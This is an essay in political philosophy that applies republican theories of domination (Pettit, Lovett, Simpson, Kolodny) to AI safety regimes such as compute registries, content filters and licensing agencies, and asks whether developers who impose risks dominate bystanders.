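# Can an AI Safety Regime Avoid Dominating the People It Governs?

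## What is domination, and how can an AI safety regime be tested for it?

In republican political philosophy, a person suffers domination when another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Republicanism is the theory that a person is free when nobody has such power over them. It is named after the Roman republic and is unrelated to any modern party. Roman writers used *dominatio* for the hold that a master, or *dominus*, had over a slave. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed this idea into a general account of what people can object to in husbands, employers and governments.

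Proposals for making artificial intelligence safe tend to give governments and companies the power to interfere with people. A government that keeps a record of who owns advanced AI chips knows whose chips to seize. A company that screens its users' requests for signs of weapons work can close an account by mistake or out of spite. Besides asking whether such powers would work and whether somebody would abuse them, republican political theorists worry that they may dominate people even if they work well and nobody abuses them.

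### The kindly master

Imagine a slave whose master is kind. The law lets the master whip him or treat him in any other way, but the master leaves him alone. All his life, the slave goes where he likes and says what he likes. Is he free?

Isaiah Berlin made famous, in the 1950s and 1960s, the view that freedom is non-interference. He pictured a choice as a row of doors. A person is free to the extent that other people leave the doors open, including doors the person doesn't want to use. If those doors didn't count, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. On this view, a person with a kindly master is free, or very nearly, because the master has shut no doors.

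The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes further consequences of defining freedom as the absence of interference. On that definition, a kind master's slaves are freer than a brutal master's, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and flattering him. Many people find this hard to accept. The slave's life is going better, but it seems odd to call the improvement freedom.

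In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. All the doors are open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion, so people walk through only with his permission. Freedom as non-domination requires open doors and no doorkeeper. The slave of a kindly master may have open doors, but he still has a doorkeeper. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated."

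Interference can also increase while domination decreases, as when a colony wins independence from an empire that barely governed it and its new parliament passes far more laws than the empire ever did. This case matters more for AI than the first, because every safety rule interferes with somebody. If freedom is non-interference, every rule reduces freedom, and the only question is whether the loss is worth it. If freedom is non-domination, people can be free under strict rules and unfree under an agency that has never refused anyone a licence.

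Interference can do harm even when it doesn't dominate anyone. Critics of republicanism have imagined a community that regulates every detail of life by public, non-arbitrary rules, and hardly anyone would want to live there. A safety regime could likewise be stifling without dominating people, so a test for domination detects only one of several kinds of wrong.

A deeper objection is that non-domination is just a roundabout name for being secure against interference. A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that an overseer (whoever or whatever holds the power) interferes wrongly only if it turns hostile. Then the chance of wrongful interference is

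P(hostile) × P(interference, given hostility).

Suppose one overseer has a 1% chance of turning hostile, and nothing would stop it if it did. Another has a 20% chance, but courts would block 95% of its attempts. The chance of a hostile attempt succeeding is 1% in both cases, so someone who cares only about security should be indifferent between the two overseers.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want protection to be as strong as possible in each scenario where the powerful party is minded to interfere, however unlikely that scenario is. That means keeping the second factor low whatever the first one is. Pettit (2026) explains why in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper prepared for a colloquium at New York University that September. He gives two grounds for concern about a power over you. One shrinks as the chance of its use shrinks. The other is that you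 are under someone's power, which remains true however unlikely its use is. This is probably the main crux of the dispute, and anyone who isn't concerned by the second ground will find much of republican theory unmotivated. Such a person still has a practical reason to look at the second factor, because outsiders can inspect what a court is able to block but can hardly inspect an official's future moods.

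### The definition, term by term

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it is able to interfere arbitrarily in some of the choices open to the other. Lovett and Pettit restate this in terms of freedom, saying that a party is free in a choice to the extent that no other party has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice.

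A, the dominated party, is a person. B, the dominating party, can be a person or an organised group, such as a company or a state. Because groups count, some critics conclude that domination is inescapable. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal across changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them. By that definition, a guardian AI, a system with enough power to prevent catastrophe by overriding human choices, could be B however benevolent it was. Storms and diseases cannot be B. Whether markets or customs can dominate by themselves is disputed. Republican theorists usually answer that they help agents to dominate.

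To *interfere* is to remove one of A's options, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. Seizing a developer's chips removes an option. A fine replaces one, since "train the model" becomes "train the model and pay." Falsely telling a researcher that the law forbids her experiment misrepresents one. A reward that people can turn down does not interfere, because it adds an option and keeps the old ones. A government that offered laboratories subsidies for accepting inspectors would therefore not be interfering with them.

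*Voluntarily* means at B's will. Pettit adds that B must know it has the means, since someone unaware of a power cannot choose to use it. A does not need to know that B has this power, so people who learn years later that an agency could have cut off their work were unfree all along, even if they felt at ease.

The phrase *to the extent that* makes domination a matter of degree. Domination is worse when B could interfere heavily, when B's power is lasting, and when B would lose little by using it.

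### What makes a power arbitrary

The remaining term is *uncontrolled*, or *arbitrary* in the older vocabulary. Republicans call power arbitrary when its holder can use it at will because nothing outside the holder checks it. They don't mean that its use is random or unreasoned, as the word suggests in everyday English. Pettit stresses that the term is a description and not a criticism. An official who can revoke licences at will has arbitrary power even if every revocation so far has been wise.

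In 1997, Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judged those interests. *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006) emphasizes the word "forced." Power can track people's interests through luck or kindness, as a kindly master's does, but it is still arbitrary if nothing forces it to. Pettit's example of non-arbitrary interference is Ulysses' crew, who keep him bound to the mast on terms he has set. For a state, the interests that count are those that citizens share and are ready to avow.

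By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit preferred to define dominating power as power that the people under it do not control. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she begs. If she asks for it that night and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

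According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on republicanism, only the clarity of the wording changed. There is good evidence for this, since the 1997 book already mentions controls, and in 2006 Pettit described non-arbitrary interference as interference controlled by the person who experiences it. Still, the two wordings can lead to different verdicts if taken literally.

Suppose that a well-meaning agency licenses large AI training runs. Every year a board of auditors surveys citizens about what they want from AI, and it strikes down any licensing decision that goes against the answers. The board picks its own members. Citizens can't instruct it, replace it or appeal to it. By the older wording the agency's power is not arbitrary, because something outside the agency forces it to track people's interests as they see them. By the newer wording it dominates, because the people under it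 control neither the agency nor the board. (A defender of the older wording could reply that the board is now the arbitrary power, since nobody forces *it* to do anything. But that reply brings control back in.)

Frank Lovett, Pettit's co-author, offered a third, procedural reading in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. He argued that power is not arbitrary when effective rules that everyone concerned knows about reliably constrain it. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its own privileges and let independent judges enforce them. Lovett thought this would leave the others less dominated than before, even though the rules still favour the group. He even allowed that apartheid, run strictly according to its rules, might have stopped dominating people while continuing to oppress them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the natural reply that a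 whole group can write the rules for everyone else while consulting only itself.

Both sides have a point in the case of AI. If the leading laboratories wrote a safety code for the whole industry and impartial judges enforced it, a small developer would have less to fear from any particular inspector but would have had no say in the code. It is better to ask separately whether enforcement is impartial and whether the people governed have a say in the rules than to settle which of these defines "arbitrary."

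The three readings agree that the check has to be an *external control*, meaning one that does not depend on the power-holder's own goodwill or self-restraint. A company that promises to use its powers gently, but can withdraw the promise, still dominates people, as a kindly master does.

### Which choices, and how much protection?

Republicans ask for security in the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. They don't ask for security in every choice, which nobody can have. Speech, association, movement, work and ownership are the standard examples of basic liberties, though the list changes with technology. A basic liberty must also be one that everyone can exercise at the same time without spoiling it for one another. Driving on whichever side of the road you like fails this test, so the rules of the road take no basic liberty away.

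Pettit also separates upstream liberties from downstream ones. If you have the upstream liberty to communicate, you have the downstream liberty to send a particular message, provided that sending it is compatible with other people's basic liberties. Much in AI policy depends on whether a choice falls under a basic liberty in this way. Using a chatbot to write a pamphlet looks like a downstream case of speech. Training a system that could help strangers start an epidemic looks more like driving on the wrong side of the road, so banning it need not infringe a basic liberty. But the powers used to enforce the ban might well infringe one if they let an official read private messages or shut someone out of a profession.

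Pettit uses the *eyeball test* to judge how much security is enough. People have adequate protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without a reason that comes from the others' power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid, so a timid person who is well protected passes and a defiant person with no protection fails. It doesn't require complete protection, because trivial penalties don't matter much and the prospect of public disgrace is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful.

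The eyeball test concerns private power, including that of corporations. Its companion for state power is the *tough-luck test*. Whatever a government decides, some people lose. Pettit's 2026 paper gives the example of residents who learn that the state will build a prison in their backyard. The system passes if the losers have good reason to think that the decision was bad luck and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will.

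The test depends on what would have happened without ill will or favoritism. An official may have disliked the residents, but the test is still met if the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway. The residents may also be wrongly convinced of a plot. Similarly, a start-up might be refused a permit to train a large model while its bigger rival gets one. The refusal was tough luck if the same rules, properly applied, would have turned down that application from anyone, but not if it depended on somebody's ill will or friendship with the rival.

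Pettit then separates three powers by which a state could fail:

- *Corralling power* is the power to keep people inside a jurisdiction. The remedy is a constitutional right to leave.
- *Discriminatory power* is the power to single some people out and treat like cases differently. The remedy is the rule of law: general, stable, public rules, applied in the same way by different agencies, and probably also a division of government that keeps judges independent.
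- *Discretionary power* is the power to choose the rules at will, even if they then apply to everyone alike. Here Pettit relies on elections, on public scrutiny of appointed officials, and on citizens' ability to contest what the state does in the courts, in the media and in the streets.

He sketches these remedies to show that the idea is coherent, not that any existing state has achieved it. The two tests also have no numerical threshold. An assessor can use them to decide what to look for, but must still exercise a good deal of judgment.

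### AI safety regimes and the people under them

An AI safety regime is any standing arrangement that aims to prevent serious harm from AI by limiting what people may do. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes a compute registry (an official record of who holds advanced AI chips or runs very large training jobs), continuous monitoring of what people do with AI, the filters and account bans that companies apply to their own products, government powers to halt a model's release, and a guardian AI. It excludes one-off emergency measures unless they stay in place.

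An AI safety regime governs developers, chip owners and users. Developers need its permission to build things. Chip owners may have to register, report or hand over property. Users have requests refused or accounts suspended, and often can't tell whether a company or a government was responsible. In that case both of Pettit's tests apply, one to the company's power and the other to the government's.

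The regime's monitoring may collect bystanders' messages even if they never use an AI system. Bystanders also have an interest in the regime succeeding, since an accident would hurt them as much as anyone.

Pettit's account is hardest to apply to people abroad, because its remedies depend on citizenship and a foreigner has no vote on another country's chip controls. In that one respect, foreigners resemble the colonists under a neglectful empire. But Pettit doesn't think that every exercise of state power over outsiders dominates them. He writes that a country that refuses someone entry does not dominate that person in any straightforward way, because it isn't imposing its law on them. By the same reasoning, a country that declines to sell chips to a foreign company does not straightforwardly dominate it, but a country that keeps the power to switch off chips the company already owns may.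 For the wider problem, Pettit looks to an international order that would protect peoples from domination by one another and by multinational bodies.

### Five questions for any regime

Pettit's tests and his three kinds of power can be turned into questions that apply to a company or a machine as well as to a state.

1. **Does anyone outside the overseer check it?** The check must have force when goodwill runs out. A review board whose members the overseer can dismiss is not much of one. Discretion by itself is no failure: the US Federal Reserve has plenty, and republicans can accept it as long as the bank answers to a public understanding of its goals and of the means it may use.

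2. **Can people leave?** They might leave a country, or only a provider, and the cost matters. A user with three comparable services to choose from depends less on each. A worldwide regime raises a special difficulty. Pettit excuses the fact that everyone must live under some state on the ground that no agent brought this about or keeps it going. Governments that built a global AI regime by treaty, and kept it running, could not borrow that excuse.

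3. **Can it single people out?** This is about capacity, so a clean record doesn't settle it. The record still counts for something, however. The political scientist Ian Shapiro points out that Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over Americans of the left and the right in the 1950s, and that the left had far more reason to fear him. An assessor should ask whom the regime could target, and also whom it has in fact targeted.

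4. **Who chooses the rules?** Pettit does not want specialist regulators to stand for election, because they would then have reasons to please a faction. He would have them appointed, under conditions of transparency and accountability. What the public needs to control is the regulator's brief and the terms on which it works. The question is whether the governed share in that control, and which of them are left out.

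5. **Can an affected person challenge a decision and win?** This is *contestability*: the ability of those affected to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. They need to know that there was a decision and roughly why, and they need somewhere to take the complaint. In some warehouses, software already assigns the work, cuts people's paid hours and even dismisses them, and the workers typically have no way to contest what it does. A complaints form would not help them much if the person reading it had no authority to restore the hours.

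## Can any power strong enough to protect people avoid dominating them?

A check on an overseer works only if somebody is strong enough to enforce it. Courts can restrain an agency because the rest of the government will back them, and in a democracy the people can restrain the government as a last resort. But a people strong enough to do that could surely also crush any one of its members. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) used this worry to argue that nobody who lives among other people can be free in the republican sense. If he is right, every AI safety regime dominates people, as does every alternative, and we can't use the tests of domination to tell a good regime from a bad one.

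### The argument that nobody can be free

Republicans of Pettit's kind divide up the work of protection. The state protects people from one another, mainly through the criminal law, and the people protect themselves from the state. Simpson argues that this arrangement defeats itself. Slightly compressed, his reasoning runs:

1. A person is free only if there is external control over everyone who is able to interfere in her choices.
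2. The state is able to interfere in everyone's choices.
3. So somebody must control the state, and since all of us live under some state or other, it has to be the people.
4. The people control the state by being ready to resist it together: by voting, protest, civil disobedience and, at the limit, revolution.
5. People who can act together against a state can also act together against any individual.
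6. Only their own self-restraint stops them.
7. Self-restraint is not external control, so the people dominate every individual.

A republican who says that a scattered public has no real power over an individual until it organises must also accept that it has no real power over the state until then, which leaves the state dominating everyone. If the scattered public does have that power, it dominates the individual.

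The same problem arises with any small group of people who could overpower you by joining forces, not only with the public as a whole. In their reply to Simpson, Lovett and Pettit give the example of a café where the other customers could, on a whim, band together and throw you out. If all that prevents this is their sense that decent people don't do such things, then by Simpson's reasoning they dominate you. The same reasoning implies that even kings, presidents and generals are dominated, since a conspiracy could overthrow them.

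### Three masters and a slave

The answer depends on whether people who *could* act together already have the power they would have if they did. A hypothetical slave with three masters tests this. No master acting alone can interfere with him, but any two acting together can.

- **Coordinated masters.** Two of the masters work together against the slave. The third is kind and takes no part.
- **Nearly coordinated masters.** One master is ready to interfere and wants a partner. The other two are kind and refuse.
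- **Uncoordinated masters.** All three are kind.

Lovett and Pettit added the coordinated case for completeness, and nobody disputes that the two masters dominate the slave there. In the nearly coordinated case, Simpson thinks that each of the kind masters dominates him, because a change of heart in either would be enough to bring on the interference. (The hostile master, oddly, does not, because she has already made up her mind and nothing more that she does alone can make it happen.)

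Simpson's argument depends on the uncoordinated case, which is the one most like ordinary life. He gives two reasons for thinking that the slave is still unfree. One is that the slave still has reason to flatter the masters. He is now in danger only if two of them turn against him, but he still depends on their goodwill, and republicans treat the need to keep powerful people happy as a mark of unfreedom.

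The other reason comes from caste violence in rural India. A young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker worries him. But an angry Brahmin, from the highest caste, is looking for someone to join in an attack, which leaves the Dalit at the mercy of the bystanders. If every villager sincerely gave up believing in caste, the Dalit would draw his water without worrying. Simpson says that only the villagers' moral convictions would have changed, and republicans hold that a master's convictions can't make his slave free.

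The slave is in less danger in the uncoordinated case. Suppose each kind master has an independent 10% chance of turning hostile. In the nearly coordinated case, the slave suffers if at least one of two kind masters turns hostile, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In the uncoordinated case, at least two of three must turn hostile, and the probability is 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 2.8%, about a seventh of the risk. But republicans can't base their case on this difference, because they deny that a power stops dominating when its holder becomes unlikely to use it.

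Someone might insist that domination always involves a single will. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, once formulated a test along these lines without endorsing it. An agent passes the test if its decision to interfere would result in interference while everyone else's will stayed fixed. If three kind masters can interfere only by acting together, none of them passes, so none of them dominates. Simpson replies that the test misses powers that obviously exist. If three officials must turn their keys at the same time to launch a nuclear strike, they can launch one together, although none of them can do it alone. Similarly, people can carry out a revolution together that none of them could carry out alone. If the test showed that the three masters don't dominate, it would also show that the people have no power over the state.

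He also rejects the idea that an equal say is protection enough. A gang member whom the rest of the gang attacks may have had as much influence over the gang as anyone else. Social norms don't solve the problem either, he thinks, because disapproval alone deters few murderers, and anything stronger depends on people who are willing to impose it. Machines might one day protect people without any will being involved, he remarks in passing, but people can't. (On Pettit's definition of an agent, a guardian AI would not be such a machine.)

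Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring external control and admit that freedom depends on civic virtue, meaning other people's moral resistance to the temptation to gang up. Civic virtue is an old republican theme, but if other people's inner restraint can make someone free, it becomes hard to explain why a slave whose master is firmly committed to leaving him alone is not also free.

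### What it takes for a group to have a power

Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that the people must control the state, that self-restraint doesn't remove domination, and that domination would be inescapable if every possible group had the powers he describes. They deny only that every possible group has those powers.

They ask us to picture a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Many people live along the route. Any two of them could attack her successfully, though nobody could do so alone. Take two neighbours at random and suppose, generously to Simpson, that both would like to attack her and would be glad of a partner. Can they do it? Lovett and Pettit say no, because wanting to is only one of three conditions:

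1. Each wants the two of them to interfere.
2. They share an awareness of this: each knows that the other wants it, knows that the other knows, and so on.
3. They share an awareness of a strategy, such as a time and place to meet.

In a healthy society, it is hard even to find out whether the awareness condition could hold, because a would-be mugger who sounds out his neighbours about attacking joggers seriously risks disgrace. Two would-be muggers living near each other therefore stay unaware of each other, and the jogger has no reason to flatter every pair of residents along her route.

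A group can dominate without wishing to interfere, as long as its members are placed so that, if they came to share the wish, they would all know it and know how to act on it. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a *capable team*, and contrast it with a merely potential team, which would first have to acquire the ability. Simpson's description of the three masters leaves out which kind they are. They dominate the slave if they lack only the desire to interfere, but not if they also lack an understanding about how to act together.

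This is convincing about the jogger but less so about the slave. Three masters who know one another could agree to act together after one conversation, so the slave would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Lovett and Pettit accept that he has reason to fear them. They say that his fear comes from the probability that the masters will *acquire* a power over him, whereas the eyeball test concerns only fear of a power that somebody already has. They compare the test to checking whether a child who had measles still has spots, which shows whether the child has recovered even though spots can have other causes. Simpson had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that it separates domination from the need to ingratiate oneself, which was much of the reason for caring about domination. He seems to have a point when a group needs only one conversation to become able to act together. His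 objection has much less force when applied to the claim that whole publics dominate everybody.

Lovett and Pettit argue that the conditions that enable the public to resist a government also tend to prevent it from persecuting an individual. Citizens can resist because they know that others will back a protest against abuse, and because civic groups already know how to organise one. Where people have these expectations, anyone who tries to raise a mob against a random neighbour can expect opposition. The public is therefore already able to act together against the government, but only potentially able to do so against the neighbour. Lovett and Pettit don't claim that this is true of every democracy, since in some the authorities frighten people out of protesting, and in others people are too indifferent to protest.

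This retains part of Simpson's view. In his reformed village, the villagers' change of heart prevents an attack on the Dalit. But an angry Brahmin who looks for a partner now meets refusal and probably anger, so for him the obstacle is external. It is internal only if we treat the whole village as one agent restraining itself, and a village with no shared plan of attack is not such an agent. Republicans can therefore keep the requirement of external control, but they must concede that institutions can't supply all of it, and that everyone else's unwillingness to join an attack is part of what protects each person.

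### Can the people lift the check?

Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion more directly, without requiring the public to form a mob. If the people can check the state, they can harm someone just by "lifting" the check and letting the state do the harm.

Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of group. A local council that works to reduce dangers to the public can make new plans when circumstances change. A team of lifeguards has a few plans ready, say for a swimmer with cramp or one carried out by a current, and acts on whichever fits. Pettit thinks the people in a democracy are like the lifeguards. Elections give them a plan for choosing legislators, and rights of speech and legal challenge give them plans for contesting what officials do, but they have no plan for picking on an individual. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules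 give them no way to attack cyclists together.

Pettit also says that having a plan for checking the state does not give people a plan for ceasing to check it. He sees the same mistake in the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that subjects keep a despot in power by paying and obeying him, and so could bring him down by stopping. Although each subject can count on the others to go on obeying, none can count on the others to stop.

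A majority can dominate, however, if it does have a plan for lifting the check. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café in a southern US state in the early twentieth century. The other customers are white, and they all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest won't object, and that if he refuses to go, they will help to force him. They are a capable team, and they dominate him even if they let him stay.

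Suppose the whole county resembles the café. White voters know they will re-elect a sheriff who ignores attacks on Black residents. White jurors know they will acquit the attackers and that nobody they care about will hold it against them. Voting and jury service already give these people a way to lift the check on the state, because both are ready-made plans for controlling how officials use force. The majority has learned to use them for some residents and withhold them from others. The comparison with drivers fails in the same way in a town where everyone knows the police never prosecute a driver for forcing a cyclist off the road.

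Pettit would probably accept this verdict, since he wants everyone to share equally in control of the state, and in such a county they don't. He says a people might gain the power to persecute a group by declining to protect it from the state, but he treats this as a future possibility, to worry about in proportion to its likelihood. In the county, the people already have that power. His answer to Kolodny therefore shows that a people *can* control a state without dominating individuals, which defeats a claim of impossibility, but not that any particular people does. This is most doubtful for members of unpopular minorities.

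### Kolodny's alternative: no inferiors

Kolodny (2024) thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order*, a short introduction to his book of the same name, he proposes a value of "noninferiority". He argues that people object to standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that we can't explain this objection by appealing only to fair shares of goods and respect for natural rights.

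One person can rank below another by being under the other's power, by having less power over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives an example in which nobody's power differs. The announced legal punishments for assaulting white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaulting Black people. Both sets of punishments deter equally well, so Black people are just as safe as white people, but the law still ranks them lower.

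Kolodny uses a list of *tempering factors* to explain why many hierarchies are harmless. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) illustrates several of them. A flight attendant can give passengers orders only on the plane, and a teacher can tell students what to do only about certain things. An inequality of power is also less troubling if it comes from a single chance encounter, if it is easy to walk away from, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way, for example as citizens. None of these factors is present in bondage or caste.

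Why can only natural persons be superiors? Kolodny's reason is that a hierarchy ranks its members, and a ranking has to compare like with like. He regards it as a kind of category mistake to say that a person ranks below a state or a corporation. That doesn't let the state off, because officials make its decisions and officials are people. Pettit lists the further conditions under which, on Kolodny's view, officials' power stops being a superior's power:

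- impersonal reasons justify the inequality of power;
- officials use the power only to serve such reasons;
- their decisions apply to themselves as well;
- citizens have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use the power;
- officials answer to citizens, and citizens don't answer in the same way to officials.

This theory avoids Simpson's problem because neither the customers in the ordinary café nor the public outranks you. It also leads to a different conclusion about the gentle giant, a case that Icardi discusses. The giant lives alone on a hill and could crush the nearby community whenever he liked, but he has no wish to. Republicans say that he dominates the community, whereas Kolodny says that nobody there is his inferior.

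Pettit objects to the same feature. For Kolodny, an inequality of power becomes subordination only if the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit uses the example of Nora and Torvald, the wife and husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If subordination is the problem, he argues, then a Torvald who is full of goodwill and regrets the power the law gives him has solved it, and the law doesn't strictly need to change. Worse, the weaker party acquires a duty to be defiant. These are serious problems, because an AI safety agency with well-mannered, public-spirited officials might pass Kolodny's test even if nothing obliged them to stay that way.

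Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions for officials are ideals that they ought to live up to or constraints that others enforce. If others enforce them, most of the conditions amount to the rule of law, and the practical disagreement with republicans becomes small. Kolodny also leaves open whether the equal opportunity for influence is strictly required, which is strange given that everyone has to live under the power in question.

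Some republicans have moved towards Kolodny's position. Gädeke (2019) distinguishes domination from merely opportunistic power. In Icardi's account of her view, a mugger who catches you alone does not dominate you if any passer-by would stop him, but a man who attacks a woman in a society whose norms put men above women does dominate her, because his power over her doesn't vanish when the circumstances change. Icardi recommends this view to Kolodny's critics because it would also deal with the example of the ordinary café. Kolodny replies that it is really a theory of hierarchy under the name of domination. The theory works best for racist cafés and sexist laws. It is less clear what Gädeke could say about somebody whose enormous power owes little to social norms.

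### The general who kept his missiles

In 2003, the philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. Gaus, who in the example had never heard of the general, accepts that he was less secure than he had supposed. But he finds it absurd to say that he was less free, or that he became freer on the day the general gave the missiles away.

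Republicans can answer Simpson by treating the customers in the ordinary café as people who might one day acquire a power, and discounting the danger according to its likelihood. That answer doesn't work for the general, because he already has his missiles. Frank Lovett has tried to exclude him on other grounds, arguing that domination requires a social relationship in which the parties have to take account of each other. Bryan (2021) rejects this in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, because people can be at the mercy of someone they know nothing about. He accepts Gaus's verdict that the general did make people less free.

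Bryan then tries to soften the verdict. He says some dangers don't count, such as threats that would arise only if human psychology or the laws of nature were different. When a remote threat does count, he suggests using it to find specific gaps in people's protection that governments could close. If the general was able to gain control of nuclear missiles, then presumably the rules on weapons were lax, nobody enforced them, and no international body kept track of decommissioned missiles. Some countries might also have had no defences against a launch, while others did.

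This is a better answer than it may look. Gaus's example seems absurd partly because the general is a harmless eccentric and the decade passed without incident, and people find the kindly master hard to object to for the same reason. If the general were instead a private collector of dangerous pathogens, or someone who had quietly kept a copy of an AI system that can design them, few would say the arrangement was fine because he had a settled disposition to leave everyone alone. One can still insist, with Gaus, that the people at risk lack security and not freedom, but which word is right hardly matters for deciding what to do about the collector.

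The difficulty is how far the remedies go. Paul Sagar, another critic, points out that the oil producers' cartel OPEC could raise prices sharply and hurt people all over the world, so by the same reasoning it makes nearly everyone unfree. Bryan accepts that as well. He would like effective global regulation but admits that it would have a drawback for republicans in particular. A global order that locks in more protections leaves fewer decisions to citizens, whose control over their government was supposed to stop it from dominating them.

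That drawback is a good reason to want adequate protection and no more. Lovett and Pettit say that total protection is impossible, since no defence works every time. They also reject the charge that republicans ignore probability, since they want societies to make non-domination as probable as they can. But they refuse to count a defence as adequate just because nobody is likely to test it.

Pursuing total protection would also defeat its own purpose. To ensure that no two neighbours could ever plan an attack on the jogger, a government would have to watch every pair of them and probably read their messages. That would reduce the threat from her neighbours but greatly increase the threat from whoever was watching.

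### Strength and the form of control

An AI safety agency has staff, procedures and a chain of command so that it can act when it decides to, unlike two strangers who live beside a park. The points about awareness and strategy may clear the public of dominating people, but they can't clear the agency. (AI systems that can signal to one another quickly might meet the awareness and strategy conditions more easily than people do.) Requiring several officials to agree doesn't by itself clear the agency either. The three officials with the nuclear keys already know the procedure and one another, so they have joint power however reluctant each of them may be.

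So the defence of a strong agency has to be that somebody else controls it, and Pettit's answer to La Boétie shows how demanding that is. People with no ready plan for resisting the agency don't control it, however numerous they are and however much they dislike what it does, and consulting them doesn't change that. Simpson notes that Pettit's theory could, in principle, do without elections. A government might work out what people want from their searches and social media posts, and people would still control the government if the process gave each of them equal influence and they stood ready to resist when it ignored the results. Without that readiness, the government could disregard public opinion even if it knew perfectly what people wanted.

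Suppose two agencies can each shut down any data centre in the country within an hour. In the first, the director decides, and anyone who objects can write to the director. In the second, a shutdown lapses after a few days unless a court hears from the owner and confirms it, and voters can replace the legislators who set the agency's brief. The court and the voters can check the second agency but cannot order a shutdown themselves, so they have no ready way to use its power against anyone, as Pettit's reply to Kolodny requires. As in the racist county, the check could still fail for one unpopular group if judges confirmed every order against it. But the two agencies are equally strong, and only the first gives everyone who runs a data centre a reason to flatter its director. A much weaker agency that could only impose fines could well dominate those owners more than the second agency does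 if nobody had the authority to overturn the fines.

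## Would people be less dominated if there were no AI safety regime?

If nobody could shut down a data centre, its owner would not need to stay in a regulator's favour. But anyone an accident there could hurt would depend on the owner to be careful. Some philosophers think this dependence is also domination. If they are right, abolishing a safety regime may only replace domination by a regulator with domination by one or more data centre owners.

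General law would still apply without an AI safety regime. A developer who needs nobody's permission to train a model can still be sued, and the police can still arrest its staff for crimes. The comparison is therefore between general law alone and general law plus a standing arrangement aimed at AI.

### The risk-taker as master

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

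Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that this was a complaint about domination. They define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. They say that self-driving car companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and that no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. The companies could therefore impose the risk whenever they pleased (*at will*) and without a serious penalty (*with impunity*). Following Pettit's early work, Maheshwari and Nyholm treat power that meets both conditions as arbitrary. The cars didn't injure the boy, but their argument doesn't require an injury.

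Their other main example comes from the start of the Covid pandemic, when contractors sent janitors to clean offices without telling them that infected people had been there. A janitor who refused a shift might lose her job. How hard it is to leave partly determines how much someone depends on a risk-taker. A swimmer also runs risks at a coach's discretion, but can usually find another coach.

Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows:

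1. Developing advanced AI exposes bystanders to grave risks.
2. Exposing people to a grave risk interferes with their choices.
3. Without a safety regime, developers decide at will, and largely with impunity, whether to impose such risks.
4. So developers dominate bystanders, even if they are careful and nothing goes wrong.

Bystanders to AI are in some ways worse off than the janitors. A janitor can leave her job, even if doing so is hard, but nobody can move out of range of an epidemic that an AI system helped someone start.

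### Is a risk an interference?

Suppose the boy walks to school past the test cars every day and always arrives safely. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that he has still lost an option, because the company replaced his option of walking safely with a riskier one. This fits Pettit's definition of interference fairly well, since a risk changes an option much as a fine does. "Walk to school" becomes "walk to school and perhaps be killed." The legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares risks to death traps laid in your path. Even if you happen to step between them, you have fewer safe ways to go.

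The second step of the argument works for accidents only if running a risk is itself an interference. A company can't decide to have an accident, only to run the risk of one, so if the accident were the only interference, a careless developer would have no power over its neighbours that it could use at will. A sceptic might say that only the crash would interfere with the boy and that until then he is merely under a power, but for accidents this would leave no such power for him to be under. Oberdiek's comparison with a trap seems good enough to support the second step when the risk is grave. It is much less convincing for slight risks, since few people would call one more car on the street a trap.

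Maheshwari and Nyholm say that people can exercise dominating power negligently or recklessly as well as on purpose. This is in tension with Lovett and Pettit's requirement that the interference be voluntary, although Pettit's 1997 book excludes only pure accidents and not conduct that we could call negligent. The sensible reading is that the decision to run the risk has to be voluntary. A developer that switches off safeguards for a test makes that decision, whatever outcome it hopes for. A developer that had no means of knowing its system was dangerous has not decided to run the risk, so it endangers people without dominating them, though each warning weakens that excuse.

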